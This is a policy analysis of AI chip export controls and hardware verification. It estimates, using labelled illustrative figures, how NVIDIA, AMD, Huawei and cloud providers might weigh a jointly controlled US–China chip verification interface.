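### What NVIDIA has sold

| Arrangement | What the American government asked for | Sales |
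|---|---|---|
| Expanded Validated End-User status, January 2025 | Security measures, reports and inspections at the data centre | BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply |
| H20 and MI308, August 2025 | 15% of revenue | About $50 million of H20s in the October 2025 quarter, and $390 million of MI308s in the following quarter |
| H200 and MI325X, January 2026 | Testing, a volume limit, customer checks and 25% | NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the October 2026 quarter, then stopped |

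American approval has not led to many deliveries. From December 2025 to May 2026, vendors asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). At $30,000 each, the approved chips would bring in about $26 billion. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals for 75,000 NVIDIA chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but the records list the orders as "not shipped". In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

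By then Beijing was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At $30,000 each, the stockpile would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times NVIDIA's reported Chinese sales for the quarter. Either NVIDIA hadn't counted most of those chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

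On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping these chips altogether. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, didn't explain why. The American government hadn't withdrawn its permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said days later that he didn't expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

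NVIDIA's data-centre chip revenue from China is therefore close to zero, apart from diverted chips and any products it counts elsewhere. In the financial year ending January 2025, China brought in $17.1 billion, or 13% of the company's revenue, including PC chips. The $2.4 billion in the October 2026 quarter was only 2.2% of data-centre revenue. NVIDIA already excludes Chinese data-centre chips from its forecast, so Beijing has few sales left to take away if NVIDIA accepts an interface that Beijing dislikes.

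### Why both governments have to agree

The potential gain is much larger than the current revenue. Suppose that full access to China would bring NVIDIA $20 billion a year. At a gross margin of 70%, and with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government, NVIDIA would keep 45%, or $9 billion. But it earns this only if both governments permit the sales. If their decisions are independent,

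M = V × (a₁b₁ − a₀b₀)

where V is the $9 billion, *a* is the probability that Washington permits the sales, and *b* is the probability that Beijing does. The subscript 0 means without the interface and 1 means with it. Suppose that without the interface *a* is 50% and *b* is 10%, so the chance that both agree is 5%. The table shows three possible effects of the interface. All the probabilities are invented.

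| Effect of the interface | Washington | Beijing | Both | M per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reassures only Washington | 80% | 10% | 8% | $270 million |
| It reassures both | 80% | 50% | 40% | $3.15 billion |
| It reassures Washington and alarms Beijing | 80% | 5% | 4% | −$90 million |

Most of the possible gain would come from winning Beijing's acceptance. An interface that looked American could leave NVIDIA worse off in China than having no interface, so the company has a commercial reason to want real joint control.

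American and Chinese rules can also conflict. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the H200s the American government had licensed to each Chinese company had to stay outside the mainland. In November 2026 the American government moved to limit chip sales to data centres abroad that planned to give Chinese companies remote access. Together, these restrictions could make it hard for a Chinese company to use the chips either inside or outside the mainland.

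Even with both governments' consent, V may be smaller than $9 billion. When chips are scarce, a sale to China may only replace a sale to someone else. NVIDIA may also be able to sell China weaker chips that need no verification. AsiaOne cites reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a combined list price above $35 billion. If NVIDIA delivers these, the companies may buy fewer H200s. Chinese policy also favours domestic chips. NVIDIA's chips become less valuable to Chinese developers with each year they spend adapting their software to domestic ones.

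### Suspicion of a foreign hand in the chip

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. It told NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into the chip) in the H20 and to submit documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had said NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that there was one.

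The suspicion had some basis, however. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. The trackers were separate devices, hidden in the packaging or sometimes inside the server, so they aren't evidence about the H20's design. But a buyer who found one would have good reason to wonder what else had been hidden in the shipment.

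It is hard to know how many sales NVIDIA lost because of the inquiry, since Chinese officials were also urging companies to buy domestic chips and had reportedly taken offence when the American commerce secretary called the H20 NVIDIA's fourth-best product. Chinese companies seem less worried than their government. According to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. Companies that expected the chips to spy on them or shut down would be unlikely to pay that much.

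The Chinese government's refusal to admit chips should therefore count in M, as a lower *b*, while T should cover customers who could buy the chips but choose not to. Most of T would then arise outside China. NVIDIA earns about $315 billion a year in gross profit from data centres outside China, based on the October 2026 quarter and assuming the company-wide gross margin. If the interface reassured both governments and M were $3.15 billion, losing 1% of data-centre sales outside China to distrust would cancel the whole gain.

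The experience of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, gives a rough idea of how large such a loss could be. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed extensive American surveillance of the internet. Cisco's orders from China fell 18% in the quarter ending that October, and an executive said the revelations were making customers there hesitate. But orders from Brazil and Russia fell even further, and Cisco partly blamed weak economies, so distrust probably explains only some of the decline. Customers could also turn to Huawei, which didn't have the same connection to American intelligence. If every accelerator vendor had to include the same interface, a customer who disliked it would have fewer alternatives, and T would be smaller.

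### The Clipper chip argument

In August 2025 NVIDIA answered its critics with a statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that kill switches, which let someone else disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a single point to attack and undermine trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper chip as its main precedent.

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves to listen to calls. Each chip sent an identifying code at the start of a call so that investigators knew which key they needed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the code's checksum, which guards against errors, had only 65,536 possible values. A user could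 try false codes until one passed, then make an encrypted call that investigators couldn't trace to the right key. The chip attracted few buyers outside the government, which gave up on it within a few years.

The Clipper chip is a good example of government access losing customers, because buyers avoided a product that had it. It is weaker evidence that government access helps hackers. NVIDIA says the chip's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system, but Matt Blaze's method only let users escape government surveillance and didn't let strangers listen to their calls.

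The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that checking a chip's location is very different from decrypting its owner's data. In its preferred method, the chip answers a timed signal, which locates it to within about 50 miles. The check wouldn't reveal what the chip was computing, and a chip that moved would keep working normally. The vendor could add the check through a software update, and it wouldn't rely on a secret algorithm as the Clipper chip did. The group also notes that the bill it supports doesn't require kill switches. These points hold for a location check that works as described, but a buyer who distrusts the vendor would still have to take the vendor's word that the update contains nothing else. The same signing key could also be used to approve a different update next year.

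In its statement, NVIDIA approves of optional monitoring software that the user controls and rejects permanent controls in the hardware. Its Fleet Intelligence software met that standard until NVIDIA made it compulsory for neoclouds abroad, which went beyond optional monitoring but did not add a kill switch.

The strength of the Clipper argument against a neutral interface depends on what the verifier asks for. Firmware fingerprints and signed replies used to check location don't let anyone stop a chip. Activity counters reveal something about a customer's work, but not the customer's data. The argument is strongest against a system that lets outsiders withhold permission for a chip to run, because anyone who stole or misused their keys could shut down a data centre.

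### Whether joint control would reassure buyers

A Chinese buyer of NVIDIA chips already depends on the American company to sign firmware updates. NVIDIA could sign an update that slowed or disabled the chip, and the American government might order it to. The buyer can refuse the update, but would then miss security fixes. If the chip accepted only updates that NVIDIA and a Chinese reviewer had both signed, neither could introduce a harmful change alone. Joint control could therefore make the chip safer for the buyer than it is today.

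If a chip needs both signatures to keep running, either side can shut it down by refusing to sign. A safer design would require both signatures to change the firmware but let the existing firmware run indefinitely. The verifier could still detect a chip that had stopped reporting, and the governments could deal with it outside the hardware.

Some buyers would still be suspicious, because inspectors might approve the verification block but miss a hidden function elsewhere in the chip. Some might also take the interface as proof that governments wanted access to the chip all along. Buyers in other countries, such as India or Brazil, might not be reassured that China and the United States share the keys, and would probably trust the operator more if their own governments had a say in it.

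Joint inspection is therefore more likely to help where buyers already suspect the chip, as in China, and to cause trouble where they don't. NVIDIA could limit T by showing customers exactly which data leaves the chip and letting them record it. A discrete module would make this easier, since customers could examine the traffic between it and the verifier.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

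The best precedent for selling inspected technology to a wary government is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. Huawei's telephone and broadband equipment was already in British networks when the centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. The staff could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment before operators installed it.

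In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised the arrangement because Huawei was effectively policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments and British network operators. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

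The board's early annual reports were fairly positive, but in 2018 it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed no risk to national security. One reason was that the centre couldn't reliably build the software Huawei was shipping from the source code it had read, so its reviewers might have approved code that wasn't on the network. An accelerator vendor would face the same problem, so it should make its firmware reproducible before inviting reviewers.

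The 2019 report found serious weaknesses in how Huawei wrote software. One mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. But British officials didn't believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Inspection had helped Huawei answer the accusation of spying, but it had also hurt the company's reputation for engineering. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software.

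Ericsson and Nokia, Huawei's main rivals, had no similar centre publishing their faults. If only one vendor is inspected, it can look worse than its competitors because outsiders know more about it. A common interface would reduce this disadvantage if every vendor had to meet the same standard and reviewers reported on all of them.

In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in its 5G mobile networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020, and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment they already had.

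Although it was only a small laboratory, the centre had helped Huawei stay in the British market for about ten years. But it couldn't protect Huawei from a decision made in Washington. American pressure on Britain had been growing for some time, so the official reason may not have been the only one. The case is an imperfect guide, because telephone networks are harder to replace than accelerators and Britain alone controlled access to its market.

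Microsoft made a less elaborate offer in 2003, when it began letting approved governments read the Windows source code. China joined that year, and Microsoft later opened a centre in Beijing where officials could examine its products. This access didn't protect every sale. China excluded Windows 8 from a central government purchase in 2014, though Microsoft kept a large business there.

### Access that lasts

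A vendor has to start paying for verification before it knows how long the access will last. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because once one side has made an investment it can't take back, the other side can demand better terms. For instance, a government might ask for activity counters after the vendor has opened its firmware, or close the market again.

American policy on chips has changed often enough to make this a serious concern. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, four months after issuing it. The announcement left companies unsure which licence requirements still applied, and BIS didn't issue guidance until a year later, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Samsung and SK hynix lost their Validated End-User status at the end of 2025. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that they received annual licences instead, which makes a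 factory's supply of equipment depend on a new decision every year. The American government tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the week Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

The risk is greatest for an on-die security block, because the vendor may have to spend years on the design before it can sell a chip. If there is a 30% chance each year that one of the governments abandons the deal, the deal has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of surviving a three-year design period. A vendor can change its existing firmware much faster, so it doesn't have to wait as long for a return.

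For NVIDIA, the engineering cost is so small that even a 34% chance of regaining access to the Chinese market could justify it. The losses NVIDIA can't reverse matter more. Reviewers won't forget the trade secrets they have read, and customers who left because of the interface may not come back.

The two sides could reduce the risk by exchanging small concessions. A government might license 50,000 chips when the vendor supplies fingerprints and documents, and another 100,000 once reviewers have finished examining the firmware. If the government stopped there, the vendor would still have gained something from each step. The vendor would also keep some leverage as long as the interface needed its help with every firmware release. Handing over full control of its signing keys would end that leverage, so the vendor should ask for the firmest guarantee first.

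Guarantees could include a fixed licence term, a long notice period, or compensation if a government closes the market early. The H200 rule offers none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in the rule that it can change its export controls without advance notice or public comment. Chinese import approvals are at least as easy to withdraw, because officials often instruct companies privately. A vendor would need promises from both governments that their agencies couldn't quickly undo.

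## How the balance differs for NVIDIA, AMD, Huawei and the cloud companies

A different term of G matters most for each vendor. NVIDIA could lose more to customer distrust than it would gain in China. AMD has little lock-in to protect, but it needs enough new sales to cover the engineering cost. Huawei can't make enough accelerators for its home market, so access to foreign customers would help it little, and the Chinese government would probably make the decision anyway. For Google and Amazon, the interface would mostly expose their own AI work to inspectors.

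### NVIDIA

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). They put nothing in writing and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account, but if he is right, technical feasibility isn't the company's main objection.

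The association's letter may also not reflect its other members' views. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that NVIDIA's general counsel helped direct the group's lobbying. An unnamed former official of the group said that NVIDIA had vetoed statements acknowledging national security concerns.

Transformer describes NVIDIA's real worry as a lack of trust among its customers abroad, which would make T the largest of its costs. T also grows with NVIDIA's sales, while the gain from returning to China stays about the same. Mint reports that NVIDIA expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter after October 2026, up from $115.8 billion, so each percentage point of sales lost to distrust would cost it more.

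Foster's plans could add to that distrust. He intends to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. A foreign customer who accepts a location check today might reasonably worry that its chips will later need permission to operate.

### AMD

AMD looks like a natural supporter of a neutral interface. AMD backs UALink and Caliptra, and its programming system, ROCm, is mostly open source. Few customers are locked in to its accelerators, so R is close to zero. But an interface that shares only evidence wouldn't help customers leave CUDA, so AMD would need another reason to pay for it.

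AMD has been cautious about tracking so far. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, citing Politico, reports that AMD and NVIDIA asked the Trump administration to help remove restrictions on chip sales to China from the annual defence bill, and that they also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. AMD doesn't appear to have published a position on location verification. Its lobbying isn't good evidence of how it would respond to a neutral interface, because the Chip Security Act, an American bill, would burden AMD without binding Huawei or opening the Chinese market.

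AMD has its own diversion problem. *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'* (Shilov, 2026) reports an accusation over export-restricted AMD radio chips that were apparently easy to buy in China. AMD attributed their availability to diversion. These chips aren't AI accelerators, but the case suggests that P matters to AMD too. Complying with the Chip Security Act might also cost AMD less than its lobbying implies, because the bill would accept site inspections or sworn declarations from companies as well as signals from the chips, according to Infobae.

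The Chinese market is worth much less to AMD than to NVIDIA. In May 2025 AMD estimated that the new licence requirement for its MI308 would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue that year. Since the requirement began in April, that suggests about $2 billion for a full year. AMD's data-centre business brought in $16.6 billion in 2025.

AMD also depends on a few very large buyers. OpenAI, for example, agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years. Such buyers are mostly American and might not mind an interface that the US government had approved. But if, to use illustrative figures, one customer accounted for a fifth of AMD's accelerator sales and had a 10% chance of leaving over the interface, AMD's expected loss would be 2% of those sales. AMD would therefore probably consult its main customers before taking a position, and adopt theirs.

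### Why Huawei's accelerators sell

Huawei is now too large for an agreement to leave out. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's expected chip revenue for the year at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion. Neither article cites a first-hand source, but the figures are compatible. If Huawei ships as many accelerators in the second half, its revenue would be about $10,500 per accelerator, roughly a third of the price of an H100.

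ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claimed the company had overtaken NVIDIA in China but admitted that NVIDIA's share was hard to measure. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that no one has independently verified the claim. It is plausible, since Huawei's $12 billion a year averages $3 billion a quarter and NVIDIA sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the October 2026 quarter, though NVIDIA's figure leaves out smuggled chips.

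Chinese policy is a large part of the reason. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. The Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. Since January 2026 Chinese government buyers have also had to treat qualifying domestic products as 20% cheaper when comparing bids, so a domestic bid of 120 yuan counts as 96 and beats a foreign bid of 100.

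Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's AI chip market will reach $67 billion in 2030, with domestic companies holding 86% of it, up from less than half in 2025. If the forecast is right, Chinese vendors will sell about $58 billion of AI chips at home in 2030, nearly five times Huawei's chip revenue in 2026. Huawei has much more to gain from keeping Beijing's favour than from pleasing any foreign government.

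### What Huawei is short of

Huawei's main difficulty is making enough good chips. China's chip factories can't buy EUV machines, which print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, so they use older equipment that makes dense chips slower and more expensive to produce. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator. Huawei announced its own version in 2025.

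*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs trained language models at 60–70% of the speed of NVIDIA's H100, which went on sale in 2022. In four-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise and suits trained models, the estimate is about a seventh of the speed of NVIDIA's newer B300. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking very large numbers of chips.

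Huawei still can't meet demand. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers still train their models mostly on NVIDIA chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them. A limit on training would therefore affect Huawei less than NVIDIA at first. But if Huawei's later chips are good enough for training, an agreement without Huawei would not cover some of the largest training runs.

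The shortage makes foreign markets much less valuable to Huawei. Suppose it can make 1.1 million accelerators a year and Chinese customers want 1.5 million. If an agreement let Huawei sell 200,000 abroad, it would have to take them away from Chinese customers, so it would gain only the difference in price. If that difference were $1,000 a chip, the gain would be $200 million a year. The 1.1 million is about twice the shipments Townhall reports for half a year, and the other numbers are illustrative. Kiến Thức reports that Xu cited the shortage as the reason Huawei has no plans to export accelerators on a large scale, though countries with urgent needs may get a limited supply.

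### American limits on Ascend

Even if Huawei had chips to spare, American rules would discourage foreign buyers. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who bought, used or serviced an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without a licence risked a penalty, because it believed Huawei and its suppliers had probably broken export rules by using American technology to design or make the chips. BIS first announced that using an Ascend chip "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, then removed those words. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law.

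Such a purchase soon proved sensitive in Malaysia. A deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips there.

The guidance could also hinder verification. It makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse what it can do, so a laboratory could probably take one apart. But fitting a discrete module to an Ascend in a working data centre might count as servicing the chip, and the engineer could need an American licence. Writing the specification would be easier, because American rules let companies share some less sensitive technology with Huawei while they work on public standards. NVIDIA and Huawei could probably sit on the same committee, even if NVIDIA's engineers couldn't work on the resulting product.

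### What could move Huawei, and why Washington's interface couldn't

Huawei would benefit most from access to better factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, also made Huawei's until American rules stopped it in September 2020. If TSMC could make Huawei's Ascend chips again, Huawei could sell more of them and charge more for each. Access to foreign memory would also help, but Huawei would still need a factory to make the processors. Foreign customers would become valuable only after one of these restrictions had eased.

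US policy is moving in the other direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that its changes to the rules for factories and packaging companies will increase oversight of companies from certain countries that have their advanced chips made elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that a factory now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in most countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorized. If an Israeli company needs special approval, Huawei is very unlikely to get it in return for publishing firmware fingerprints.

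If an interface tied to Washington required every accelerator to register its identity, verifiers would also learn how many Huawei makes, which the company has good reason to hide. American officials currently have to guess. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, which is hard to reconcile with Townhall's figure of more than 300,000 shipped in the first half alone. Old stock may account for some of the difference. In 2024 the research company TechInsights found TSMC silicon inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. The silicon had apparently reached Huawei through another Chinese company. Records of when and where each chip was made would help Washington find and close such routes. NVIDIA already publishes its revenue and names TSMC as its manufacturer, so it would have much less to lose from a registry.

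The registry would reveal less if a neutral operator gave each chip a random identifier and reported only the number of chips in each declared data centre, leaving out batch numbers and factories. The operator would still have to count the chips, but the Chinese government could ask for the same count from NVIDIA's customers in the United States.

Huawei might also gain sales by refusing the interface. The Townhall column describes how, after the United States put satellites under strict export rules (ITAR) in 1998, foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free". If only American accelerators had to carry the interface, Huawei could similarly advertise chips without it. The column argues against new chip rules, so it may overemphasize this effect, and Huawei has few chips to export at the moment. But its incentive to refuse would grow with its output. An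 agreement that covered Huawei from the start would remove this incentive.

Beijing would have trouble accepting on Huawei's Ascend chips the kind of tracking that made it suspicious of the H20. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The law might not cover a treaty verifier, but Huawei would surely ask the government before sending it anything. Beijing might accept an interface if China had partial control of its keys and servers. Huawei would still need a reward that was worth something despite the shortage of chips.

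### Cambricon and other Chinese vendors

Cambricon, the best known of Huawei's Chinese competitors, is much smaller. It reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, up from 65 million yuan a year earlier, and a profit of about 1 billion yuan. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, so, like Huawei, it has trouble using foreign factories. One of its largest shareholders belongs to a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, so the state has influence as an owner as well as a regulator and buyer.

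Biren, which makes AI graphics processors, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hart. If an interface cost $50 million a year to build and maintain, an illustrative figure, it would take about 14% of Biren's annual revenue at that rate. Smaller Chinese vendors would probably join only if they could copy an open design or the government paid. But they have no large foreign business to protect, so they would lose little by following Huawei once it had agreed.

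Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators and use many of them in their own clouds. They have more in common with Google than with Cambricon, except that they must follow Chinese policy on which chips to buy.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Customers usually rent Google's accelerators (TPUs) through its cloud, so they depend on Google's software, storage and prices. A common format for evidence would not change that, so R is close to zero. M is also small for now, since Google isn't trying to sell TPUs to Chinese data centres.

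The main cost would be the exposure of Google's own work. Suppose inspectors see 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of their full speed for 90 days. They could multiply these numbers and conclude that Google had used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, probably to train one large model. They would also know roughly when the run had ended. A competitor with this information could guess the size of Google's next model and prepare for its release. If that cost Google $1 billion once every ten years, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, twice the $50 million assumed for engineering. (All of these numbers are illustrative. The loss belongs in E, along with other trade secrets.)

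NVIDIA's customers would run the same risk, which enters NVIDIA's own balance as T when those customers object. Google is both vendor and customer, so it would notice the harm immediately. Inspectors could reduce the risk by having the chips report only whether a run had passed an agreed limit. They could also publish totals several months later, which would protect most launch plans, but inspectors who wanted to stop a run in progress would need the readings sooner.

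Amazon would face much the same choice with its Trainium chips. In October 2025 it said it had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips running in a project for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Readings from these chips would reveal Anthropic's plans as well as Amazon's. Google is in a similar position, since Anthropic agreed the same month to use up to a million of its TPUs. Both companies would probably want their largest customers' consent before accepting a verification interface.

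Amazon already has some of the equipment a verification interface would need. Its Nitro system puts security and network functions on separate cards in each server. Amazon says the design gives its own staff no way to read a customer's data, and in 2023 it published the security company NCC Group's review of such claims. A similar card could serve as a discrete module. But Amazon makes the cards and controls their keys, so a treaty verifier would have to replace or jointly control the part that signs the evidence.

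These companies are also large buyers, and a common interface would save them money if verification were going to happen anyway. If each additional verification system cost an illustrative $1 million, a company with chips from four vendors in each of 50 data centres would need three fewer systems per site and save $150 million. A buyer's interests can also differ from a seller's. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign customers in buying advanced chips, while NVIDIA opposed it.

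Microsoft supports that bill but may not welcome tracking. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* notes that the pending bills could hurt Microsoft and OpenAI because both are trying to build data centres abroad. The best agreement for a cloud company would probably check the chips it buys and the chips its competitors run, and reveal as little as possible about its own. Its competitors want the same, so all of them might accept a rule that reveals only totals.

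### A worked comparison

The table applies G to the three companies. The first row gives the profit each company would earn each year from full access, and the second gives the profit it already earns that distrust could threaten. NVIDIA's $315 billion is an estimate based on its accounts. Every other number is illustrative.

For NVIDIA and AMD, access means sales to China. AMD's $500 million is based on $2 billion of sales, a gross margin of 50% and a 25% fee to the American government. For Huawei, access means foreign factories and memory, which would let it sell another $8 billion of chips. Huawei doesn't publish a margin for its accelerators, so the table uses an assumed margin of 50% for those sales and for the $12 billion of sales expected in 2026.

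| $ million a year | NVIDIA | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from full access | 9,000 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Existing profit exposed to distrust | 315,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| P, penalties avoided | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E, engineering | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| R, rents lost | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **G if the chance of access rises by 35 points and distrust costs 0.5%** | **+1,435** | **+110** | **+1,320** |
| G if access rises by 35 points and distrust costs 1% | −140 | +85 | +1,290 |
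| G if access rises by 35 points and distrust costs 5% | −12,740 | −115 | +1,050 |
| G if access rises by 3 points and distrust costs 0.5% | −1,445 | −50 | +40 |
| G if access doesn't change and distrust costs 0.5% | −1,715 | −65 | −80 |

In the first case, for example, NVIDIA's M is 35% of $9 billion, or $3,150 million, and its T is 0.5% of $315 billion, or $1,575 million.

NVIDIA's result depends mainly on the assumption about distrust. Even with the 35-point gain, G turns negative once NVIDIA loses more than about 0.96% of its existing profit to distrust. If it lost nothing to distrust, a 3-point gain would make G positive. NVIDIA therefore has good reason to spend money reassuring customers.

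AMD can tolerate more distrust, up to about 2.7% with the 35-point gain, because China is worth more to it relative to its other accelerator sales. The fixed cost is harder for AMD to recover. With distrust at 0.5%, the chance of access has to rise by 13 points for AMD to break even. A shared security block that cut its engineering cost to $20 million would lower that to 7 points. AMD would therefore probably support a cheap common design that comes with sales to China, but oppose an expensive one that doesn't.

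The last row is the realistic one for Huawei today, because nobody is offering it foreign access. If someone did, Huawei would probably be easy to persuade, since it breaks even when the chance of access rises by only 2 points. The table leaves out Beijing's reaction. If the government disliked the interface and its agencies and state companies bought less, costing Huawei 10% of its existing profit, M would fall by $600 million. The chance of foreign access would then have to rise by 17 points to make up for it. An interface that Beijing approved would avoid this loss.

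### When a government gives the instruction

G describes what a company would choose for itself, but both governments can overrule that choice. China Money Network puts Huawei's government grants at 7.3 billion yuan in 2023, about 1% of that year's revenue and less than its critics sometimes suggest. Beijing has more influence through the rules that steer customers to domestic chips. It could also easily cover what Huawei would lose by cooperating. That loss is $80 million a year in the last row of the table, less than a tenth of Huawei's 2023 grants.

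The American government can influence NVIDIA without passing a law. In November 2026 NVIDIA's board rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return as chief executive, then reinstated him days later. Thai PBS World's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes President Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." The board said it had acted in the company's interest, and it had a commercial reason to reinstate him, since NVIDIA's share price rose by more than 31% that day. The dispute was not about verification, but NVIDIA would probably still carefully consider a president's request to support a neutral interface.

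A vendor that takes part because a government told it to may do only the minimum. Huawei could publish a specification that nobody else can use, and NVIDIA could take months to supply fingerprints for each release. Government pressure can get a vendor to sign up even when G is not positive, but the vendor's engineers will probably do better work if the company also expects to profit.

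## Whether national mandates and procurement rules are needed

A vendor might refuse to adopt a neutral interface alone, for fear of losing sales, but accept it if its rivals did the same. If the vendors would gain enough by adopting it together, they only need to coordinate. Otherwise, someone has to compel them. NVIDIA and AMD sell to the same customers, so they may well have to be compelled, whereas NVIDIA and Huawei barely compete today, so assurance that the other will adopt it too might be enough. The mandate closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, would bind NVIDIA and AMD but not Huawei, and would give the verification evidence to only one government.

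### A game between two vendors

Suppose that two equally large vendors each decide whether to adopt the interface. Adopting costs a vendor *e* = $50 million a year. If only one adopts, some of its customers switch to the other, which moves *s* = $300 million of yearly profit from the adopter to its competitor. If both adopt, neither loses sales, because customers have no vendor without the interface to switch to. Each also gains *m* from market access, which governments grant only when they can check every vendor's chips. The table shows the change in one vendor's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting. All the numbers are invented.

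| This vendor | Its rival | If *m* is $500 million | If *m* is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Adopts | +450 | +150 |
| Refuses | Adopts | +300 | +300 |
| Adopts | Refuses | −350 | −350 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

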